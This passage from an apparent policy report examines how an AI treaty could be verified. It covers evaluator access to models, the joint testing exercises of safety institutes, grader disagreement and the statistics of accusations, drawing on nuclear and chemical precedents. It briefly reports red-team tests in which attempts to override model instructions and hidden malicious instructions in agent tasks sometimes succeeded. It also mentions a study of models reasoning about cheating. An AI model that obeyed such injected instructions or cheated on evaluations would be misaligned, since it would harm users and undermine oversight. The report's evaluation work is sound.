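The costs are rough guesses for auditing one company. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. At that level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they gather most of their own evidence but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, an assumption a treaty verifier could not make.

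AAL-4 audits would not rely on that assumption. They would require tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, short-notice site visits, staff interviews and several audit teams that share no equipment or suppliers. Auditors would also destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought such audits might be necessary to verify cooperation between the United States and China. They considered them infeasible at the time, but thought they might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

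### What CAISI and UK AISI have

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other government agencies may take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

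Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the new agreements build on earlier voluntary ones. NIST's announcement specifies no minimum period of access, no secrecy rules and no right to publish results. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant this kind of access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. METR has disclosed more about its terms than either institute, as its assessments of Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol show.

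CAISI has also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged weaker in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI did not need the company's permission. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private, CAISI could have tested only what the company chose to offer the public.

UK AISI has had similar access to American models. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with details of how their model safeguards work and their known weaknesses. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to compel access and would need legislation to get it. Its access is also uneven. UK AISI's study of cheating had to leave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis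 of how models reason about cheating, because the institute lacked full access to their reasoning.

### The withheld models of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Only some US organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to US and foreign partners. OpenAI still let UK AISI test its new Astra model that week. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

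UK AISI could presumably still use Fable 5.1, which went on general sale, as any customer could. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards. Those safeguards would have hidden some of the abilities UK AISI most wanted to measure.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The three models were already on sale when the request became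 public, so it was too late to test them before release.

A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and added that the developers were American companies. Unless the policy was newer than the official suggested, US agencies must have finished reviewing Astra before UK AISI tested it.

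The US government had been tightening its control over access for months. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, officials met technology leaders to finalise a pre-release security review of advanced models. The review would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

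The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the reversal followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times (2026), in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, reported that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. UK AISI received the next Mythos model, version 5.2, before its release in November.

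Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It may have been longer for Mythos 5.1, since 40 days passed between the model's release and the news of the reversal. Most accounts describe a request from Washington, but Butcher writes that the White House ordered companies to stop sharing models and that Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 as a result.

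Losing access for 17 days is a setback for a body that advises on model safety, but it could be disastrous for a treaty verifier. At the speed used in earlier examples, 10,000 chips could complete nearly six training runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time, and each would reach the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

The episode would also give a Chinese government reason to doubt UK AISI's independence as a tester, since it can lose its access to American models whenever Washington objects. This complicates Cavanaugh and Camilleri's argument that UK AISI could act as an honest broker on AI security because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

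### Access that a law or treaty compels

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring access by law instead of relying on developers' consent. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that software uses to query a model, or by other technical means, including source code. It can now fine a developer that refuses. If the White House asked an American company to withhold a model from the AI Office, the company would have to weigh that request against a possible fine.

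The documents matter for verification because developers must record the compute and time used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption. These records resemble a treaty declaration. But the AI Office would mostly check the developer's own figures, and its powers over general-purpose models do not include a right to enter a data centre. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a treaty between rival states would probably have to cover those systems.

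Nuclear and chemical inspectors have rights of entry. In states that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit many locations at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' notice when they are already on the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state can negotiate how much the inspectors see, but it has no right to refuse the visit. A government that turns inspectors away breaks its agreement, whereas UK AISI had no such agreement to invoke in September.

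### The institutes' access beside a verifier's needs

The table below compares the institutes' usual access and the AI Office's legal powers with what a verifier would need under a treaty limiting both training and capabilities.

| | CAISI and UK AISI | EU AI Office | Treaty verifier's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Many leading models before release, by consent | Mainly models offered in Europe | All covered models, including those for internal or military use |
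| Reduced model safeguards | Often | Can request | Yes |
| Raw reasoning | For some models | Can request | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and internals | Very limited | Can request | Yes, under conditions that protect the weights |
| Training data and logs | Rarely, if ever | Developer's documents, and more on request | Complete records that the operator cannot alter later |
| Chips and computing use | No routine access | Developer's own figures | Chip registers, meters and usage logs |
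| Buildings | No right of entry | No right of entry under its model powers | Visits, chip counts and cameras |
| Staff | Occasional interviews | Answers to formal requests | Private interviews and protected whistleblowing |
| If the other side refuses | No penalty | Fine | A treaty violation |

The institutes have their best access in the first three rows of the table. That access helps verify only one of the four claims in Baker and colleagues' framework, that a declared model has the properties the rules require. To show that no large training run went undeclared, a verifier would need the records and physical access listed in the lower half of the table. A better contract for pre-release testing would not provide these, because it would still cover only the models the developer chose to submit.

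The technical obstacles to physical access are fairly small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers on-site inspection of data centres deployable now and cites another assessment that found no technological hurdles to periodic visits. The main weakness of inspection is that it needs many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The political obstacle is bigger, because states would have to let foreign inspectors in.

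Permanent inspectors are less unusual in some other industries. Scher and colleagues point out that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Their draft treaty still allows access to vary, so foreign inspectors might get less physical access to the most sensitive data centres and rely more on automated checks there.

### The risk to trade secrets and weights

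Companies and governments have good reasons to resist deeper access. Even the token probabilities that help a tester can reveal part of a model's design. A language model uses a list of internal numbers to compute a score for every possible token. A tester can collect these scores for many prompts and find how many vary independently, which reveals the length of the list and gives a clue to the model's size. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients (signals showing how each weight affects the output) could reveal parts of the model or even its weights. Evaluators who work with several companies may also carry ideas from one to another, and a dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack.

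Inspectors would also add to an existing security problem. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, says AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. A company could argue that it should not admit foreign inspectors until it can prevent such theft. A supporter of inspections could reply that hostile states may be able to steal the weights anyway, so carefully controlled visits would add little risk. Both arguments have some force, but the second weakens as companies improve their security.

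Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Testers can use even some white-box methods through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can also work at the developer's site, with temporary accounts, access limited to what they need, and a log of everything they do. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a "clean team" examines a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions where those secrets could give its own side an advantage. Confidential computing could protect both sides' secrets, although UK AISI's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

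These replies are more convincing when the verifier is an auditor the company can sue than when it is an inspector sent by a rival government. A confidentiality agreement and the threat of losing a professional licence would do little to deter an intelligence service. For treaty inspections, physical protections are stronger, such as a trusted cluster that only the agreed result can leave. Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors who come to count AI chips do not see unrelated secrets.

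Some of the access a verifier lacks would reveal much less than the access the institutes already have. Counting chips and reading an electricity meter reveal nothing about a model's weights, while testing a model without its safeguards shows which dangerous tasks it can do. A state might therefore accept chip counts before it let a rival's evaluators test its best model, even though no institute's published agreement provides for chip counts.

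## Joint tests and whether institutes reach the same result

Two laboratories with full access to the same model may give it different scores. A treaty finding would have to be reproducible by the other side's laboratory, whose staff might hope to overturn it. The most direct evidence on whether laboratories agree comes from three joint exercises that Network members completed in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025.

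### One model, three sets of scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise as a pilot. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with public weights, on public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
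| School mathematics, first scores | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 6.5 |
| School mathematics, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 1.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 9.4 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The three teams shared their code and output logs, read transcripts together, and traced the differences to small choices about how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long that text could be.

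On the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions, while the American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompt. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. The stated margins of error, 0.3 and 0.4 points, did not account for the choice of prompt. If a treaty had set its limit at 80, the American institute would have found a violation and the other two would not.

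The reading scores do not contradict each other, because the American team had found better prompts. A second laboratory would need to repeat the test with the American prompts and settings to confirm the result. The mathematics error is more worrying because Singapore's first score looked sound until the teams compared results. A laboratory working alone would have had little reason to look for a fault. If all three teams had made the same mistake, the comparison would not have revealed it. The correction also depended on the teams sharing code and logs, which rival states might refuse to do.

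### Human and automated graders

The second exercise compared how people and a language model graded answers for harm, which has to be judged because there is no answer key like that of a mathematics benchmark. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine Network members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with public weights, in ten languages. The United States did not take part. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model graded the answers, as did people who knew each language.

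The automated and human grades differed for more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Japan's institute published counts for 400 Japanese answers from each model. Its staff found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the automated grader flagged 41 of them, or 51 per cent. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30, or 37 per cent. A verifier would call these percentages detection probabilities. The grader raised no false alarms, meaning that it never flagged an answer the staff had accepted. Across the exercise, the most common reason for disagreement was that a model gave a warning and then supplied harmful content. The automated grader often accepted such answers.

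The human graders could see the automated verdicts, which may have made the two sets of grades more alike. South Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed widely with one another, and a reviewer who rechecked an answer occasionally reached a different verdict. Canada's team found that a question about the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for misuse, because the copyright had expired in Canada. Graders applying another country's law might have marked the same answer differently.

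The language of the prompt affected the models as well as the graders. In Japan's tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. A treaty that required effective model safeguards would therefore have to specify the languages they must work in.

In the third exercise, the same nine members tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both parts of the exercise. In the Singapore-led part, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were open requests for help with fraud or data theft. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a hidden malicious instruction or to private information. An agent passed if it behaved safely.

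UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two automated graders disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average. The automated graders were usually too lenient, but not always. In Japan's results for one model in English, the automated grader passed 66 per cent of the openly malicious tasks and the human graders passed 49 per cent. On tasks with a hidden instruction, the automated grader passed 26 per cent and the human graders passed 66 per cent. Because the error can go in either direction, a verifier could not correct such a grader by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

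The human results also varied somewhat. One model's overall pass rate in English is 57.1 per cent in Canada's part of the report, 59.5 per cent in South Korea's and 60 per cent in France's. The teams may have treated unclear cases differently.

### Settings that moved the scores

UK AISI led the other part of the third exercise, which measured hacking skill. Itworked with the EU AI Office and Australia to test two models with public weights, which the report calls Model E and Model F. The tests were 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. All three teams started from the same settings, then each varied different ones. The results show how sensitive the scores are to those settings, but not how closely the three teams would have agreed if they had run the same test with the same settings.

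| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Largest effect; Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench |
| Prompt | More structured prompts lowered Intercode scores by up to 6 points, but the overall effect was not significant |
| Temperature | Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings; Model F changed little |
| Attempts per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
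| Token limit | Doubling it from 2.5 to 5 million added almost no successes |
| Agent tools | Removing one tool lowered scores slightly; the models found ways around the loss |

These effects may not carry over to other models. Seah and colleagues warn that a token limit that was generous for these two models could be too low for a more capable one, making it appear weaker than it is.

Repeated attempts matter more for a treaty than the table suggests. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If a model's true success rate on a task is 50 per cent, two laboratories that each try it once will get different results half the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

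Faults in the test environment also lowered some scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed runs and 13 per cent of Model E's. One task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models could probably have worked around many of these faults. Under a treaty, though, either side could cite these faults to challenge an unwelcome result.

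The report also mixes up its two models. Its data show that Model E did worse at high temperatures, but its key findings attribute the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's online summary repeats the mistake. Readers can spot the error only because the report includes detailed results. If a treaty laboratory made a similar mistake and published only its conclusion, it could accuse the wrong state without anyone noticing.

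### What the Network has standardised

Joint testing continued on a smaller scale in 2026. In January, *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reported that the South Korean and Singaporean institutes had tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work. The institutes found that agents can do so even when nobody is trying to cause a leak. UK AISI's report on the July meeting in Seoul says that members presented written guidance, and mentions no fourth Network exercise.

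*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives voluntary guidance on tests in which software or a language model grades the answers. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for automated benchmark tests that CAISI (2026) released for public comment.

Evaluators should first set an objective, then define exactly which ability they want to measure. They should always use the same scoring rules and graders so that results are comparable. Prompts and settings may vary when the aim is to find a model's best performance, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do. The different prompts in the 2024 reading test would therefore be acceptable if each institute recorded and justified its choice.

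Under the guidance, evaluators should improve their elicitation prompts on one part of a benchmark and take the final score from another part that they have not looked at. As a rule of thumb, they keep 20 to 30 per cent of the tasks for the final score. This prevents them from tailoring prompts to the test, but on a benchmark of 40 tasks it leaves only 8 to 12 for the final score. A success rate of 30 per cent on ten independent tasks has a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points either way.

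Evaluators should also keep complete logs of the model's answers and the automated grader's verdicts, along with the settings and the versions of the model and code. The three institutes needed such records to find the error in 2024. The guidance recommends common testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. Common software removes many accidental differences between laboratories. But a fault in it could give them all the same wrong answer, so a treaty verifier might want at least one laboratory to write its own code.

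To debug a test, evaluators read transcripts, look for cheating and check automated grades against human ones. They also compare early results with the developer's published scores to check that the model is running properly. That comparison depends on the developer being honest. Under a treaty, a state hiding a model's ability would publish a low score, and a laboratory that got the same low score might be wrongly reassured.

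The guidance leaves out much of what a verifier would need to judge compliance. It does not cover how to interpret results, so a verifier could not use it to determine what a score means for a treaty limit. It also excludes adversarial testing of model safeguards, which a verifier would need if a treaty required developers to keep those safeguards on. Nor does it cover human uplift studies, such as the trials with novices that Luca Righetti prefers for judging biological risks.

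The Network's guidance also excludes tests of agents, although an agent test would be the natural way to enforce a limit on hacking ability. The Network refers evaluators to other publications for these tests, and UK AISI says members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. Automated graders disagreed with people more often about agents in the third exercise than about written answers in the second. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, but the Network seems to have started with the easier problem.

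### How chemical laboratories earn trust

The OPCW designates laboratories to analyse samples for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they must pass proficiency tests to earn and keep that status. In each round, participants receive samples, such as soil or water, that may contain chemicals relevant to the treaty, but they do not know which ones. They normally have 15 days to identify the chemicals and document their evidence. A laboratory fails the round if it reports a relevant chemical that is not in the sample.

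To qualify, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and at least two A grades and one B in three successive tests. It must then keep taking the tests. A laboratory that performs poorly can be suspended, in which case it receives no real samples until it has performed well again. When inspectors send a sample away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must examine it.

The Network's exercises were not examinations of this kind, since no institute could fail one or lose the right to test models. The 2026 guidance also includes no proficiency test for evaluators. The participants were friendly institutes that chose the tasks together and had nothing to gain from a particular score. In a treaty dispute, a laboratory that wanted a low score could choose a basic prompt, a short limit on answers and a lenient grader. Each choice might look reasonable by itself, and even honest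 institutes unintentionally produced gaps of 6.5 and 9.4 points.

UK AISI's audit game could be a starting point for an AI proficiency test, with each laboratory taking the blue team's place. The standard for passing would have to be realistic, because the original blue team accused honest models in both phases and would have failed both under the OPCW's rule on false positives.

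## Past treaty disputes, error rates and standards of proof

Even a laboratory that had passed a proficiency test would report results with some error, so a government would have to decide how strong a result must be to justify accusing another state. Nuclear inspectors settled part of this question decades ago by choosing acceptable error rates in advance. In two Cold War disputes, governments made serious charges based on measurements that other scientists could not confirm or thought were wrongly calibrated.

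### The numbers nuclear inspectors use

IAEA inspections aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, rather than to account for every gram. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. How quickly inspectors need to notice a loss depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Estimates of this time assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the process.

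| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The goal at each facility is for inspectors to be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, and to check often enough during the year to notice if someone removes that much at once.

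Inspectors use statistical targets to decide how many items to check. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. Before testing, it usually sets the false-alarm rate at about 1 per cent to limit the number of discrepancies inspectors must investigate. The actual detection probability can be lower than planned, because inspectors must both select a false item and recognise it. If a sample has a 90 per cent chance of including the one false item in a store, and the instrument recognises such items 80 per cent of the time, the detection probability is 72 per cent.

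An advisory group proposed these targets in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* stresses that neither the group nor the IAEA treated them as requirements. An AI verifier could also start with provisional numbers, although a state accused on the basis of one would probably call it arbitrary.

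AI has no agreed equivalent of a significant quantity. The 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty could serve as one, with the length of the training run as the conversion time. A run of that size would take 2.9 days on 10,000 chips, less than half the shortest time in the table. The quantity would also need regular revision because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium stays equally dangerous over a decade.

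### A score of 55 against a limit of 50

Suppose a treaty forbids any model that can solve more than 50 per cent of a certain class of hacking tasks. An inspector draws 100 of these tasks at random, and the model solves 55. For a model exactly at the limit, the standard error of the score is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The score is therefore only one standard error above the limit. A lawful model with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent would score 55 or more about 18 per cent of the time, so this result does not establish a breach. It does not clear the model either, since a model with a true rate of 60 per cent could easily score 55.

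If the inspector adopted the IAEA's usual false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the model would have to score about 62 before the inspector could allege a breach. This threshold would rarely flag a lawful model, but it would miss many unlawful ones. A model with a true rate of 60 per cent would reach 62 about 38 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 55 per cent about 10 per cent of the time. To catch the 55 per cent model 90 per cent of the time at the same false-alarm rate, the inspector would need about 1,300 tasks.

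Adding tasks to a test reduces only the random error. In the institutes' first joint exercise, different prompts changed one model's score by more than nine points, nearly twice the standard error in this example, and a longer test would not have removed that difference.

Negotiators can also write some tolerance into the limit itself. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did this for its 150-kiloton limit, because weapon designers could not predict the yield of a nuclear test exactly. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the arrangements allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year under the so-called "whoops" clause. An AI treaty could treat a first score of 55 the same way and require a retest.

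### Seventy-three false alarms a year

Continuous monitoring creates a different problem, because even a small false-alarm rate adds up over many checks. Suppose a verifier checks 200 data centres every day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per check. During the year, one of them trains a forbidden model for 30 days, and the detector catches each of those days with a probability of 87 per cent. (Both rates come from the simulated power-meter detector described earlier, when it faced the best-disguised training.)

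- False alarms: 200 × 365 × 0.001 = 73 a year
- True alarms: 30 × 0.87 ≈ 26
- Share of alarms that are true: 26 ÷ (26 + 73) ≈ 26 per cent

Only about one alarm in four is true, even though an alarm is 870 times as likely on a day of secret training as on an ordinary day. Secret training is so rare that the ordinary days still produce most of the alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

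odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection probability ÷ false-alarm rate) = (30 ÷ 72,970) × 870 ≈ 0.36.

If a violation like this happened only once in ten years, about one alarm in 29 would be true.

A verifier that accused a state after every alarm would therefore be wrong most of the time, so an alarm should lead to an inspection first. Suppose that inspectors find convincing evidence at 90 per cent of guilty sites and mistakenly find it at 1 per cent of innocent ones. A positive finding would raise the odds of a violation from 0.36 to 1 to about 32 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. The inspectors would need evidence unrelated to the first alarm, such as a chip count or a re-run of logged work, because a second reading from the same meter might repeat the first mistake.

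Seventy-three false alarms mean an unnecessary visit about every five days, which an inspectorate could probably manage. It could also give priority to sites with repeated alarms. If false alarms were random, two alarms within 30 days at an honest site would happen only about twice a year across all 200 sites. The site in the example would have 26. But false alarms and missed detections may not be random. A data centre that regularly runs large batches of lawful work could set off the detector repeatedly, and a disguised run might never set it off, as happened in the simulation.

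### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

For most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above the 150-kiloton limit set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but both said they were observing it. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect explosions of this size. The dispute was over how to convert a seismic signal into an explosive yield.

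Analysts measured the strength of the first waves to arrive at distant stations and used a formula of this kind:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction.

American scientists had worked out A and B from explosions of known yield, mostly their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, explained in 1988 that hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. The same explosion therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan, and the bias correction has to allow for this. The United States had known about the problem since the 1960s. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton US explosion in Alaska in 1965.

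After the limit took effect in April 1976, the Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977, the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that a bias correction was necessary, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests. The smaller correction reduced the risk of missing a violation but made false accusations more likely.

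Some critics thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid challenging Moscow directly, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons appear compliant. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued instead that a failure to account properly for geology had led to incorrect claims of cheating.

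The government repeated its charge of "likely" violations throughout the decade. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Analysts should expect this if both countries were complying, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly higher.

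Officials also misrepresented the random error. American estimates were said to be accurate to within a factor of two, which means 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and was just as likely to measure more than 600. A state could not plan to cheat within the margin of error, because it could not control whether a test would measure too low or too high.

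Analysts could have reduced the random error by combining several kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z),

so three methods with a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5. Combining methods would not have corrected a bias that affected all of them. That required calibration, which meant recording explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. The treaty's protocol provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988. Many experts had also questioned the value of the exchange, because the original treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other declared.

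The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. The administration put the method's accuracy at a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could do about as well once scientists had calibrated the site.

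In 1988, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch CORRTEX measure an American test in a joint experiment. According to the *Washington Post*, it gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to violate the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the distant seismic stations the Americans had called unreliable put the yield at 140 kilotons, within the limit. The chief American negotiator said that the test was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with the result. The readings were within the method's stated error, but American officials had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

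In February 1990, the government stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The two countries agreed on new measurement procedures, and the treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes this progress to the success of the joint experiments. Van der Vink and Paine put more weight on politics and argue that officials who wanted to continue nuclear testing had exaggerated the uncertainties. Paine was not a neutral observer, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped place seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But the Office of Technology Assessment's analysis supports the technical part of their case.

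An AI test developed mainly on American models could have a similar bias, because its prompts and software tools might suit those models better than Chinese ones. A treaty could deal with this by requiring both sides to calibrate the test before the limit took effect, when neither could yet be accused of breaking it. Their laboratories would run the test on several models with public weights, compare results and resolve any systematic differences.

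### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying trichothecenes, which are poisons made by fungi, to its allies in Laos and Vietnam for use against resistance forces. Both sides in the test-ban dispute agreed that the explosions had happened, but these attacks may never have taken place. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) explains that the charge, if true, implied violations of both the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972.

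The evidence consisted mainly of refugees' and soldiers' accounts of a poisonous yellow rain, yellow-spotted leaves and stones they handed in, and laboratory reports of trichothecenes in some of the samples. Most of those reports came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which found the toxins in nearly 40 per cent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. But according to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008), the laboratory had worked with much larger amounts of the same toxins for years, which created a risk of contamination, and it published few details of its tests on control samples.

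Government laboratories then tried to find the toxins:

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Samples with trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental, 20 from people | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | None |

A French defence laboratory found none either. Minnesota's highest reading, 143 parts per million, came from a yellow sample. The American and British government laboratories both tested portions of that sample and could not confirm the result.

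Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. Tucker cites a US Naval Research Laboratory scientist who found that trichothecenes disappeared from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. The defenders also said that most of the samples in the later tests had never gone to Minnesota. Meselson and Robinson answer that the pure toxins are stable, and that no experiment seems to show them decaying under the government laboratories' storage conditions. The sample with the highest reading had also reached Minnesota seven months after the alleged attack. Rapid decay would also make the positive blood tests harder to explain. In monkeys, a breakdown product of the main toxin was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours, but refugees gave their samples weeks after the alleged attacks.

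An internal US report in 1987 weakened the laboratory evidence further. Of the 146 people it listed as controls, 24 (16 per cent) had tested positive. A positive result was therefore only about two and a half times as common in samples from alleged victims as among controls, though the comparison is rough because the first figure counts samples and the second counts people. The power-meter alarm in the earlier example was 870 times as likely on a day of secret training as on a day without it, and even that did not justify an accusation. Some of the controls may really have had the toxins in their blood, perhaps from mouldy food, but then a positive result would still not have been evidence of an attack.

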